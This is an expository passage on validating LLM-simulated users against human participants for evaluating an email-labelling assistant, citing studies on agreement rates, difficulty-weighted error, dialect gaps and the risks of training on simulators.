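Few developers can recruit 420 people for every new version of an assistant. Simulated users could help them narrow the choice of versions, but developers first need to know which simulated results also hold for people. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that the requirements for a simulator depend on its purpose. For questions about a category line, a simulated user should answer borderline cases the same way as the person it represents, contradict itself about as often, and stop answering at about the same point.

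One check is to build a simulated user for each participant without showing it their email labels, then compare its labels with theirs. It should match them more often than the majority view does, and a useful benchmark is how often participants repeat their own labels when asked again. Park, Zou and colleagues made this kind of comparison with survey answers. A simulation based on a two-hour interview and other survey responses matched 72.8% of a person's answers, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. A simulated user built from a short profile may therefore answer much like a typical person, even when the profile's details sound individual.

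A second check is to run the same assistant with people and with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues did this with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give more information at once and complain less. The largest gap, 14 points, is almost three times the five-point gain that the email experiment is designed to detect. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the human participants made some features of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall likeness to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

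A simulator that makes an assistant look worse isn't necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators trained on real conversations that exposed weaknesses more cooperative ones had hidden. But the four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested also produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following role-playing instructions.

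Average success rates can also match by accident, if a simulator makes hard tasks look too hard and easier ones too easy. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, therefore group tasks by difficulty and calculate

error = Σ *wᵢ* · |*sᵢ*(people) − *sᵢ*(simulated)|

Here *sᵢ* is the success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. For users in the United States, the error was 15 points. The agent succeeded 39% of the time with people on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users. Chance may explain part of the second gap, because the researchers had classified those tasks as hardest after only five failed attempts, and the agent might have succeeded at some of them on a sixth.

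The error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points), so a simulator that passes with one group may fail with another. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

When choosing between methods, their ranking matters more than their exact scores. Li and colleagues found that simulated users broadly predicted which ways of asking would work best with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments about stealing bread. In the email-address test, each simulated user followed an exact written pattern, but few people have such a pattern for identifying promotional emails. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the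 ranking holds.

That may not be enough if the developers also train the assistant on simulated users, because it can learn habits that suit only those users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant's work with people. For the email assistant, developers could train one version on simulated users who cooperate and another on simulated users who hesitate and contradict themselves, then test both with real participants, using the same mailbox.
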